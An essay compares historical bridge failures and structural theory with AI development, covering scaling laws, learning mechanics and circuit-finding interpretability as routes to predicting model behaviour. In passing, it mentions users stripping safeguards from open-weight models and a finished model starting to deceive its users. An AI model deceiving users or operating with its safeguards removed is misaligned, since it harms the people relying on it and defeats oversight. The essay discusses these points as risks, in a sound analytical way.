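People often cite the iron bridges of this period as a warning. A slide for computer engineers, USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, states that a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s, but gives no source. Thingfinder's *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020) quotes David McCullough's claim in *The Great Bridge*, his history of the Brooklyn Bridge, that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". He means bridges of all kinds, and most of the failures were on highways.

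One source for the figure of forty is *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), in which George Vose, a professor of civil engineering, wrote that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. Vose does not say what share of all bridges this was, and the quoted footnote from McCullough gives no source for the figure of a quarter.

The figure of a quarter is also hard to reconcile with the number of bridges built. If forty bridges were a quarter of those built each year, Americans were building only 160 a year. But *Engineering Success and Disaster* (Aldrich, 1999) cites an estimate that American railways had 24,450 iron bridges longer than 20 feet in 1889. Even if builders had spread that work evenly over the previous forty years, they would have finished about 600 a year, not counting wooden or highway bridges.

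Aldrich also gives the best available failure rates, for railway bridges longer than 20 feet:

| Material | Bridges in 1889 | Failures in 1888–89 | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 24,450 | 11 | 1 in 4,445 |
| Wood or unknown | 15,250 | 42 | 1 in 726 |

At these rates, an iron bridge had about a 0.6% chance of failing in 25 years and a wooden one about 3.4%. The annual rate for iron bridges would have to be about fifty times higher for a quarter of them to fail in that time. Nobody has comparable rates for the 1870s, when bridges may have been worse, and the counts leave out many collapsed trestles and some washouts and fires. The record therefore supports the claim that American railway bridges failed often, but not the claim that a quarter of the iron ones did. Recorded accidents averaged 24 a year in 1873–77, rose to 38 in 1888–92, and fell to 25 in 1896–1900, while traffic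 kept growing.

These bridges are also a poor example of practice coming before theory. American engineers had published methods for calculating the force in each member since the 1840s. By the Civil War, a skilled engineer could design every member with a safety factor of four or five. Many builders ignored these methods. When the engineer Thomas Appleton calculated that the iron in some wooden trusses was too weak, one of the pioneer builders told him, "we never use such heavy iron as that."

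But most failures had little to do with calculations of strength. Derailed trains knocked out parts of bridges, timber rotted or burned, and floods washed away supports. Aldrich attributes most of the disasters to deliberate cost-cutting by railways that were short of capital.

Engineers did learn from these accidents. Their calculations had assumed that the train stayed on the rails. Many American trusses had members joined by pins, and losing a single member could bring down the whole bridge. Charles Stowell, New York State's bridge engineer, collected failure records and showed in 1885 that such knock-downs were the leading cause of failure in pin-connected iron bridges. He found none among riveted lattice trusses. In the 1890s, new riveting tools and cheaper steel helped engineers abandon light pin-connected trusses for short spans.

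In a passage quoted in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch*, the nineteenth-century editors of the journal *Engineering News* went further and claimed that engineers had built their whole science from records of failures. They exaggerated, since Stowell's records didn't replace the calculation of forces, but their claim fairly describes how engineers learned to design for derailments.

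### Building without theory and trusting without theory

The history could support three different claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

People can build useful things without a theory of how they work. Examples include Gothic churches, early steam engines and today's neural networks. LeCun was right if he meant only this.

People can also trust a design without theory if many copies have a long record and the conditions of use stay the same. A railway passenger in 1889 could have judged the risk of an iron bridge from the failure rate, without knowing any mechanics. But conditions often change. On the Baltimore & Ohio, an engine weighed about 10.5 tons in 1835, and by 1873 the company was using engines of 52.6 tons, so even a perfect record under earlier engines would not have shown that a bridge could carry heavier ones.

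The history gives much less support for trusting a new design without theory. According to Griggs (2019), several railways adopted Nathaniel Rider's iron bridges despite criticism from Squire Whipple, who had published one of the early methods of calculation. Whipple had calculated that some of the iron would carry 26,000 psi, when accepted practice allowed 10,000 to 15,000. After one of these bridges fell in 1850, the Erie Railroad stopped using iron for a time. This was probably the wrong lesson, since wooden bridges later turned out to fail about six times as often as iron ones. Whipple's calculation offered a much more useful diagnosis than blaming iron in general, because it showed which members of one design were overstressed.

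It is hard to say how familiar a new AI model is. It may share most of its design and training methods with its predecessor, so the predecessor's record is relevant. But people will give a more capable model work that they never gave the old one.

### What trial and error requires

People can learn from failures only if they survive them, notice them and can trace them to a cause. Railway engineers met the first condition. The Ashtabula disaster killed 89 people, but other engineers were still alive to inspect other bridges, and within two months one of them thought that nearly every railway in the country had done so. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the decisive failure of an AI system would leave nobody to make corrections.

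Failures were already harder to notice. Vose complained that newspapers ignored a bridge that fell under empty coal cars, although it might just as easily have fallen under passengers. He also believed that hundreds of bridges were standing only because they had never carried their full load. One engineer refused to supervise a highway bridge because he considered the design unsafe. The county commissioners built it anyway, then cited its not yet having fallen as proof of their good judgement.

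Engineers also disagreed about causes. The bridge engineer Theodore Cooper blamed knock-downs on railway management, arguing that nobody could be expected to design a bridge to withstand a train crash. Stowell replied that engineers had to design for crashes as long as trains ran into bridges. The British engineer Ewing Matheson had criticized the safety of American trusses as early as 1874, about twenty years before engineers abandoned the light pin-connected type for short spans.

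Surviving structures are also a selected sample. Suppose one medieval workshop built 100 vaults and 95 stayed up, while another built 100 and only 50 did. Centuries later, visitors would see sound vaults by both. They could learn from these which proportions can stand, but not how often vaults built to those proportions collapsed.

### The argument from gradual release

Defenders of trial and error can answer that AI developers have met these conditions so far. Developers release models in steps, users find faults, and the failures have not prevented developers from correcting them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this kind of argument when they describe OpenAI patching its models from one release to the next.

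AI companies can correct a fault much more cheaply than the railways could. An engineer at the Missouri Pacific calculated that fitting guard rails to its roughly 10,000 bridges would cost $1.35 million, and concluded that this would exceed the savings even if the rails prevented every wreck. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it for all users at once. It can't do this with a model whose parameters it has published, and Nguyen points out that users can modify such models to remove their safeguards. A shared model also exposes all its users to the same faults, whereas a badly built bridge endangers only the people on or under it.

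AI developers are at their greatest disadvantage when tracing causes. Nguyen writes that it is often unclear whether a network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process, the data, or some combination. A developer can train a model to stop giving a particular bad answer and check that it has stopped, but she may not know whether she has removed the cause or only one of its effects. The simple experiments that Rahimi asked for would help developers trace causes, even if nobody ever finds a complete theory.

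Small increases in load can still cause sudden failure, as when a slender bar buckles. The Baltimore & Ohio's engine weights grew by only about 4% a year between 1835 and 1873, but a bridge near its limit could collapse under an engine slightly heavier than the last.

The safety factor gave the railways time to find overloaded parts before they broke. In 1885 *Engineering News* reported a bridge in New Jersey whose bolts carried 22,000 psi, more than twice the 10,000 allowed. Wrought iron broke at around 50,000 psi, so an engineer could find the problem by calculating the stress while the bolts still held. Releasing models gradually would protect AI developers in a similar way if they could measure how much closer each new model brings them to a serious failure.

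## The view that a theory of trained networks is emerging

Developers would probably need a theory of trained networks to measure how close a model is to a serious failure, and some researchers think such a theory is emerging. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call it learning mechanics in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) The fourteen authors acknowledge that theory plays little part in how people train networks today, and that most methods came from trial and error. So they agree that nobody has an equivalent of structural mechanics yet, but they expect this to change.

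One reason for their optimism is that nothing about training is hidden. A short rule makes every adjustment to the parameters:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient.

Here θ stands for all the parameters, the gradient points in the direction that increases the error fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A researcher can record every parameter at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The authors think theory is hard because so many parameters affect one another, but they offer five kinds of evidence that simple regularities exist.

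### Solvable networks and very wide ones

The first kind of evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Take one that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and suppose that the right answer is s times the input. Training has to bring the product u = ab from near zero up to s. If a and b start out equal and the steps are small, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is very slow while u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Suppose the data contain a strong pattern with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The network has learned half of the strong pattern at time 1.04, when it has learned less than 1% of the weak one. It has learned half of the weak one only at time 3.45. The second multiplication makes the network learn the strong pattern first. A network with a single multiplication obeys du/dt = s − u, and at any moment it has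 learned almost the same fraction of both patterns.

Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and others with showing in 2014 that larger networks of this type, called deep linear networks, split into independent pieces that follow such equations. The result requires simple inputs and special starting values. Real networks have non-linear steps between the multiplications, but like deep linear networks, they often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

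The second kind of evidence comes from imagining a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Theorists can then follow the whole population of units instead of each one, much as physicists derive the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. The results depend on how strongly the designer scales down the output as the network gets wider. If she divides it by the square root of the width, the parameters barely move during training, but their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In this case, called the lazy regime, training is a linear problem, and theorists can accurately predict the average error on new examples. If she divides by the width itself, the parameters have to move further and the network forms new internal features, which theorists call the rich regime.

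The same contrast appears in small networks. The paper reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with three units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's parameters grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the parameters hardly moved, even though the error fell.

Simon and colleagues liken the two regimes to elastic and plastic deformation. The analogy is physically sound, but engineers have an easier task because bridges in service normally stay in the elastic range, where the calculations are easy. Most useful networks have to form features, so they train in the other regime, which theorists find much harder. There is some evidence that fine-tuning, the lighter training that developers give a language model after its main training, is close to linear.

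### What carries over between models

The best-known practical result concerns settings such as the learning rate. Developers can't afford to train a large model many times with different settings, so they try out the settings on a small one. With the usual method, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, and the small model's setting is wrong for the large model. The theory of very wide networks gives a rule for correcting it, of the form

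η = η₀ × width^c,

where the theory supplies the exponent c and the developer finds η₀ by experiment. If c is −1, for instance, a rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. The full set of rules is called Maximal Update Parameterization. In experiments on language models of different widths, the best value of η₀ stayed nearly constant. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that developers now use the method on production-scale language models. Imbue is an AI company that funds some of this research.

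In Imbue's podcast *learning mechanics*, Simon compares the method to building a small model of the Golden Gate Bridge. A small bridge is informative only if the builder knows how stress and strain change with size, which is why model builders hang extra weights on a one-tenth scale model. The learning-rate rule makes a similar correction. It helps developers train a large model well, but not predict how that model will answer a particular request. The mathematics strictly applies only as the width approaches infinity, and it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

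There is also evidence that models with different designs come to resemble one another. Three image generators with different layouts produced nearly identical images when given the same random noise. As language models improve, their representations (the numbers inside the network that encode an input) become more like those of vision models. If this is a general pattern, a theory developed on one network could apply to many. The evidence is less secure than it first appears, because recent work found that the convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Kunin warns that objects with very many dimensions can look alike when they are not.

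### Fitting a scaling law

Scaling laws are the remaining kind of evidence, and the closest to what an engineer does when she predicts an untested load. They concern a model's loss. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Within one family of models, the loss falls with the number of parameters N in a regular way, and a common formula for it is

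L(N) = E + A/N^α.

E (unrelated to the stiffness E of steel) is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and A and α determine how fast the rest shrinks as the model grows.

Suppose a developer has trained three small models, with these invented losses:

| Parameters | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | measured |
| 100 million | 3.00 | measured |
| 1 billion | 2.50 | measured |
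| 10 billion | 2.25 | predicted |

The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 1.00 and the second by 0.50. In the formula, each reduction is the previous one divided by 10^α, so 10^α = 2 and α = 0.301. The next reduction should be 0.25, which gives a loss of 2.25 at 10 billion parameters. All later reductions together can't exceed another 0.25, so E = 2.00, which gives A = 256. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token should rise from 8.2% at 1 billion parameters to 10.5% at 10 billion.

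Without E, a power law fitted to the same three losses predicts a loss of 1.94 for the largest model, which is below the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found the same problem in Pythia, a public family of language models. A law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor to a fit to five small models reduced the prediction error for larger ones from 22% to 6% on a standard test. For a second version of the family, trained on data with fewer duplicates, the error fell only to 10%.

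Researchers have done better with more elaborate formulas. The widely used Chinchilla law adds a term for the amount of training data. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted this law and a more flexible one to small models, then predicted several larger runs, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 2.68% for the Chinchilla law and 0.50% for the flexible one. These are good forecasts, with errors comparable to the 6% modelling error for steel beams in bending, although the steel figure concerns strength and the forecasts concern an average over text.

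Forecasts become less accurate the further they extend beyond the measured models. If the third loss in the worked example were 2.52 instead of 2.50, the prediction for 10 billion parameters would be 2.29 instead of 2.25, doubling the error in one step. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the forecast moves further from the measured models, and that a change in the data or training method can change the curve itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla law did worse as the gap in computing power between small and large models widened. *Skaling* (2026) traces a systematic error to the law's assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently. The error is largest for models with very little or very much data for their size.

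### Average loss and rare behaviour

A developer who forecasts the loss perfectly still doesn't know what the model will do. Suppose one token in 100,000 completes the answer to a dangerous question, and the larger model gives this token a probability of 99%, where the smaller one gave it 1%. The loss on that token falls by ln 99, or 4.6, but the average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice in a forecast of 2.25. The law also describes only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

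*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic post by a researcher in the field, describes a view that would explain how the loss can be predictable when abilities are not. The smooth loss curve may be the sum of many small jumps, each occurring when the model abruptly acquires one ability. Similarly, the deep linear network learns the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. If the view is right, a forecaster could predict the loss accurately without knowing which ability comes next.

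Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the research they describe favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". They have a good scientific reason for this choice, since older theories that aimed at guarantees could not explain why large networks work as well as they do. But the choice means that learning mechanics could achieve everything they hope for without establishing whether a model would ever help someone make a weapon.

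Structural theory contains worst-case results, such as the safe theorem. Engineers set safety factors partly from averages, but they also need to know how widely loads and strengths vary. A scaling law gives only a single average, of a quantity that does not measure failure.

### Learning mechanics beside structural mechanics

Kunin uses bridges to explain why AI needs a theory, since engineers design a bridge directly but AI developers design only the process that produces a model. The emerging theory of trained networks is closer to structural mechanics in some of the respects that make structural mechanics useful than in others.

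Learning mechanics has more exact governing equations than structural engineering. An engineer's material law is an approximation, but the rule that adjusts a network's parameters and the arithmetic that the trained network uses to turn an input into an answer are both exact. *thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that physicists usually found special cases first and the general law later, whereas researchers in deep learning start with the general law. They lack a shortcut like superposition that would let them predict the answers to many inputs from runs on a few.

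The case is weaker on measured constants. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Hooke's law and Boyle's law, which people also discovered by measurement before anyone could explain them. This is a fair defence, since bridge designers measure the stiffness of steel too, rather than derive it from its atoms. But the stiffness measured on a test coupon applies to a beam, a cable or a ship. The constants of a scaling law are specific to one family of models and one kind of data, and no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent α.

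The constants can also depend on which formula the researcher picks. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws to the same 117 measurements on models trained on computer code. The first was

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983,

where D is the amount of training data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of data, this gives a loss of 0.282, of which 78% is a floor that no amount of data or parameters could remove. The second law fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and its floor is zero. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) adds that a law can fit the losses well without recovering the true constants. In its comparison, the kind of formula that forecast the loss best was not the best guide to how large a model to build.

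Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to have a stated range of validity. They write that every branch of physics fails under some conditions and that physicists teach these limits along with the theory. They expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or hand-made networks. However, researchers have mostly found the limits of scaling laws by exceeding them, as with the systematic errors of the Chinchilla law. Structural engineers can often calculate a limit, such as a buckling load, beforehand.

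Learning mechanics has one threshold of this type. Near a minimum, the error is roughly ½λx² above its lowest value, where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. One training step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.02 and λ is 99, each step multiplies x by −0.98 and the network slowly settles. If λ is 101, each step multiplies x by −1.02 and the network swings further out. The boundary lies at λ = 2/η, here 100. When researchers train networks on the whole data set at every step, the largest curvature climbs to about 2/η and then stays close to it. The simple formula doesn't predict that the curvature will stay there, but theorists have since explained it by including how the curvature changes from place to place.

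This resembles buckling quite closely, because a simple theory gives the point at which it stops working, beyond which a better theory applies. But the simple theory predicts a failure of training. Nobody yet has a threshold like the buckling load for failures in use, such as a finished model starting to deceive its users.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability, a separate field from learning mechanics, tries to explain particular trained networks by their internal parts. Its researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected parts that together produce one behaviour.

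*MechRL* (2026) shows how this works on GPT-2 Small. The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 12 other blocks that process it. About 32,000 connections join them. Researchers start from a narrow task. In a common one, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They then switch off part of the network by patching, which means replacing the numbers that part produces, for example with those it produced for a sentence with other names. If the prediction hardly changes, the part was not needed. They remove connections until only those that matter are left, which form the circuit. In *MechRL*, a second program learned by trial and error to remove the connections.

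To test the circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and compare its predictions with those of the whole network. *MechRL* measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the whole network's probability and q is the circuit's. If the whole network gives Mary 90% and John 10%, while the circuit gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037. If patching the entire network would give each name 50%, the divergence would be 0.368. The circuit's divergence is 90% lower than that, so researchers could give it a faithfulness score of 0.90.

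Scores like this are the nearest thing to a share of behaviour explained, although they can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one search method produced circuits about a twentieth the size of the network, for four tasks in three language models. They scored between 0.60 and 1.06 on the tasks for which the researchers had found them. On other tasks they usually did much worse, as in these results from one model:

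| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on the task with names |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Names | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic circuit even scored −0.17 on a third task. Different tasks may well use different parts, so this is not a fault in itself. The last row is more troubling, because a circuit of the same size found on mixed examples does well on both tasks, and someone who saw only its scores could easily take it for a single mechanism. What researchers find depends on the examples they search with, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks a language model can do.

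The clearest explanations concern networks trained on small mathematical tasks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, and a network can learn such sums by treating each number as an angle and adding the angles. Interpretability researchers found networks using wave-like features of this kind, and Kunin says that he and Simon later proved, within their own theory of training, why such features would appear. The observed mechanism and the theory of its origin support each other. But a 12-hour clock has only 144 sums, so anyone could test them all without a theory.

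Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies on human judgement more than on governing laws. They hope learning mechanics will do for interpretability what physics does for biology. Much of the field assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal numbers, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could, for example, establish when these assumptions hold.

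### When an explanation would justify extrapolation

A circuit with a high score still explains only the inputs researchers have tried. They would need better evidence that the explanation is right before relying on it for other inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several tests. The explanation should account for most of the behaviour and still hold after changes such as rewording the input or retraining the network from a different random start. The parts it names should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.

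Another difficulty is that patching can put the network into a state that it never enters in normal use, so its response may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an explanation faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the network was trained on. For example, if researchers test a network by hiding words, its training must have included texts with hidden words. Most language models would not meet this condition for the patching that circuit researchers use.

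A correct explanation would also need a range of validity. Hooke's law completely explains how a slender steel bar shortens under light loads, and that explanation would pass every test in the list above, but it fails once the bar buckles. Similarly, a circuit may fully account for how a model refuses dangerous requests in English, while another part of the network determines the response when the request is in code. Researchers would have to know for which inputs the circuit determines the response, and be able to tell when an input falls outside that range.

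They would also need a way to get from parts to the whole. Engineers use equilibrium and compatibility to work out how a structure will behave from the properties of coupons. Interpretability has no comparable rules for working out what a model will do from a collection of circuits, each found on its own task. Researchers would show convincing progress if they predicted, from the circuits alone, how a model will behave under conditions nobody has tried, and a test then confirmed the prediction. Engineers make this kind of prediction whenever they calculate how far a new bridge will sag under trucks before any have driven onto it.

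### Objections to learning mechanics

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. According to the reviewer, theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain known facts, and engineers who build language models say academic theory has not helped them. The reviewer accepts the rules for transferring training settings as an exception, but thinks people could have found them by experiment or with a very simple model. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics isn't meant to show what any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one.

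That last objection matters most for the comparison with bridges. Structural mechanics applies to steel in general, but an engineer can also use it to check a particular bridge. Simon and colleagues would answer that they leave the checking of particular networks to interpretability. They divide the study of networks into a physics, a biology and a psychology, and think all three are necessary. The case for an equivalent of structural mechanics therefore depends on the biology, which includes interpretability, becoming quantitative too.

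A commenter on the review is more impressed by the theory, and takes its failure to connect with the most advanced language models as a hint that the missing piece is a theory of data. The commenter notes that almost any collection of molecules will behave like a gas, whereas fatigue and fracture strength can depend on the details of the particular sample. Structural engineers can learn how stiff a plate is by testing a coupon, but not whether the plate has a crack. If average loss is like stiffness and dangerous behaviour is like fracture, then even an excellent theory of average loss would do little to explain dangerous behaviour. Nobody yet knows which of a network's properties are like stiffness and which are like fracture.

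The reviewer doubts that a theory of data would do better. Researchers showed in 2016 that networks can memorize randomly assigned labels, from which there is nothing general to learn. People have therefore known for ten years that no theory can ignore the data. The reviewer also asks why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists. Simon and colleagues reply to a similar doubt by pointing to what theorists have already explained. They admit that building up to language models will be hard, and hope partial theories will be useful in the meantime. They think researchers need a theory of the structure of data as well as a theory of how networks learn it.

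They also answer the complaint that people have looked for a theory for decades without success. They say that networks that work well are fairly recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that many more people are working on the problem. They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, though they give no dates. Structural theory was often slower. Two centuries passed between Galileo's argument about the wooden rod and the first published methods for calculating the forces in a truss. In plastic design, 42 years passed between Kazinczy's tests on fixed-ended beams and the first book on structural analysis that stated the theorems of plastic design and applied them.

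Simon expects the pieces of learning mechanics to combine into something like a comprehensive theory "in the next decade or so". Experiments on networks are much quicker than tests on steel frames, so this timeline may be realistic. Until then, developers will have to decide without such a theory whether to release new models.

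## What structural failures show about theory and margins

Pessimists about AI credit mechanics for the safety of bridges, while defenders of trial and error credit the engineers who corrected designs after failures. Margins matter to both sides, because an AI developer without a theory might still hope that a large enough margin would cover effects she had not thought of. Collapses provide some evidence on whether margins do this, as do tests in which engineers loaded a few dozen old bridges until they broke.

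### The Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge was going to have the longest cantilever span in the world, 549 metres across the St Lawrence. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished structure fell and killed 75 workers. Three engineers investigated for the Canadian government. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that the steel was good and the weather normal, and that the collapse began in the lower chords near the main pier, whose design was defective. (A chord is one of the long members along the top or bottom of a truss. These ones were in compression.)

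Engineers had a good theory of how a solid bar buckles, but each of these chords consisted of four deep steel ribs joined side by side by a lattice of small diagonal bars. The ribs act as one bar only while the lattice holds them together. Similarly, a stack of four glued planks would keep only a sixteenth of its buckling load if the glue failed. Designers had little help in calculating how strong the lattice had to be. The forensic engineer Sean Brady reports in *The Quebec Bridge collapse* that the commission found almost nothing on such members in textbooks or journals.

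Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, allowed stresses of about 21,000 psi under normal loads and 24,000 psi under extreme ones, higher than past practice had established. Samples of the chord's steel reached their elastic limit at about 40,000 psi, which suggests a safety factor of 1.7 even under extreme loads. After the collapse, the Phoenix Bridge Company, which had designed and built the bridge, tested a one-third scale copy of a chord. It failed at 26,850 psi as rivets in the lattice sheared, so the actual safety factor under extreme loads was about 1.1.

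It was probably lower still for the full-size chord. New York's building department had found that the testing machine read 15% too high in compression, and the copy's thin lattice bars were made of stronger steel than the original's. The commission describes the chord as failing below its working load. In 1904 Cooper had checked the design for its own weight, some wind and one and a half times the expected traffic. He found a stress of 26,500 psi in the lower chord, only about 1% below the stress at which the copy later failed, and wrote that it was "all right".

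Underestimating the bridge's weight reduced the margin further. When Cooper lengthened the span from 488 metres, the company didn't update its weight estimate. According to Brady, the real bridge was 10% heavier than the estimate, which raised the stresses by 7%. The commission thought that this mistake alone would have condemned the finished bridge, even if its chords had been sound.

During construction, engineers regularly measured how the bridge moved as they added weight, and a company witness said the movements agreed closely with their calculations. Those measurements tested the theory of how the bridge deformed, but not the strength of the lattice. The company had also tested 78 eye-bars, which carry tension, but no compression members, although its president had authorized any special test the engineers advised.

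A warning came when one chord's sideways bow grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. Cooper's inspector was convinced the bow was new, but Cooper and the company thought it had been there from the start or had come from a knock. Cooper ordered work to stop on the day the bridge fell.

The commission concluded that engineers could build a safe bridge of this span, but would have to use considerably more metal than if they understood steel columns better. The replacement, finished in 1917, weighed 2.5 times as much as the original design. So a larger margin can make up for missing theory when engineers know where the theory is missing. After 1907 they knew that the danger lay in the compression members, so they could make those members thicker.

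### The Dee Bridge and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Engineers at Quebec knew about buckling but misjudged one form of it. Two other bridges failed because of effects their designers had left out altogether.

The Dee Bridge in England, which collapsed in 1847, had cast-iron beams strengthened with wrought-iron ties. Engineers thought the ties gave the beams reserve strength. But as Brady explains in *The 30-year failure cycle*, the ties also compressed and bent the beams. The beams failed by lateral torsional buckling, in which a beam twists and moves sideways as well as bending downwards. The ties that were supposed to provide a margin had added to the load, and engineers couldn't have found the danger by calculating only downward bending.

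The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a span of more than half a mile and a very light deck. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York. The span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the George Washington Bridge's ratio. Investigators found that the design followed accepted practice, so it had the margins that engineers then required for weight, traffic and steady wind. In 1940 the wind made the deck oscillate until the bridge collapsed.

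Extra strength is a poor defence against this type of oscillation, because the deck's movement changes the wind forces so that they add energy to it. If each swing were 3% larger than the last (an invented figure), the movement would double about every 23 swings, so a bridge that could survive twice as much movement would last only about 23 swings longer. A designer has to stop the swings from growing, by making the deck stiffer or heavier, adding damping, or changing its shape.

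### The Hyatt Regency walkways and the Carola Bridge

Engineers could have used existing theory to prevent the 1981 collapse of two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. In the original design, long rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway and down to the lower one. If each walkway put a load P on a rod, the nut under the upper walkway would carry only P, because the load from the lower walkway would go straight up the rod. The changed design replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the upper one, so the nut under the upper walkway had to carry 2P.

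Doubling the load on a connection with a safety factor of 5/3 reduces the factor to 0.83. An original factor above 2 would have covered the mistake by luck, but a sketch of the forces would have revealed it. Górski and Skowronek report in *Human errors* that federal and county prosecutors found no evidence of a crime after twenty months, but that Missouri's attorney general pursued the engineers and the state found them guilty of gross negligence.

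Part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe on the night of 10–11 September 2024. It was a prestressed concrete bridge, in which tightly stretched steel tendons squeeze the concrete so that it resists cracking. The bridge had no traffic on it at the time, according to Leuze Verlag's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge*, so that section could no longer carry its own weight. The conference paper *The Carola Bridge* describes the design and construction as exceptionally good for their time.

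The city asked Steffen Marx, an engineer at the local university, to investigate. He concluded that the steel had begun to corrode during construction, according to TU Dresden's *Expert report on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024). Cracks then grew inside the bridge for decades, while daily traffic fatigued the metal. Bridgeweb reports that more than 68% of the tendons in the collapsed section were severely damaged, and that usual inspections could not have predicted the collapse. Marx thinks engineers could have detected the damage only by listening for the sounds of steel cracking, a method called acoustic emission.

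If 68% of the tendons at one cross-section had stopped carrying load, the bridge would have needed an original safety factor of more than 3.1 (1/0.32) to stand. This is only a rough indication, since damaged tendons may still carry some load and the 68% refers to the whole section. The corrosion mechanism was already familiar. In *A drezdai Carola híd összeomlása és a német hídállomány fenntartásának kihívásai*, Boros (2025) describes a German strategy for dealing with this type of corrosion, but says that even careful specifications couldn't cover every possibility.

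### Successful designs extended too far

In 1977 P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of structural accidents that looks for a common pattern. Brady reports that they examined 143 accidents and picked out a series of famous bridge failures:

- the Dee Bridge in 1847
- the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, whose designer had not allowed enough for wind
- the Quebec Bridge in 1907
- the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940
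- steel box-girder bridges around 1970, whose plates buckled because of small errors of shape and stresses left by welding.

The box-girder bridges that failed included the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, where 35 people died, and the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven, where four died. Both fell during construction, as Firth recounts in *Learning from history*.

Sibly and Walker argued that each failed design came from a type that had worked well. In the early examples, some effect was too small to matter for stability or strength. As engineers built larger or more slender versions, the effect grew until it caused a collapse. Meanwhile, engineers had forgotten what the design method was based on and where it was valid.

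Suppose, as an invented example, that bridges are designed with a safety factor of 2, and that the design theory neglects an effect that adds 2% to the load effect at a span of 100 metres and grows with the cube of the span. It adds 16% at 200 metres and 54% at 300, so all these bridges stand. At 400 metres it adds 128%, and the bridge falls. An engineer who knew only that the first three bridges had stood would have no reason to expect this. She could have foreseen it by comparing measured stresses with calculated ones, because at 300 metres the measured stresses would be about 50% higher.

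Suspension bridges followed this pattern closely. Wind had been destroying them since 1818, so in the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, and his contemporaries stiffened bridge decks with trusses and extra ties. This worked so well that by the 1900s engineers hardly considered the danger and gradually left out the stiffening to make bridges more slender. Before the Tacoma Narrows collapse, wind had caused small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive ones in the Thousand Islands Bridge. Engineers rebuilt the Tacoma bridge with stiffening trusses.

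Engineers can correct a fault and later undo the correction. After the Tay disaster, engineers made the Forth Bridge in Scotland very heavy. Cooper called it "the clumsiest structure ever designed by man" and said an American could have built it for half the cost. According to Brady, the second Quebec Bridge ended up looking rather like the Forth Bridge.

The engineer and historian Henry Petroski discussed the pattern and its timing. The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. One explanation is that after about 30 years a new generation of engineers has lost touch with the reasons behind a design. Sibly and Walker offered the interval more as a point for discussion than as a serious observation.

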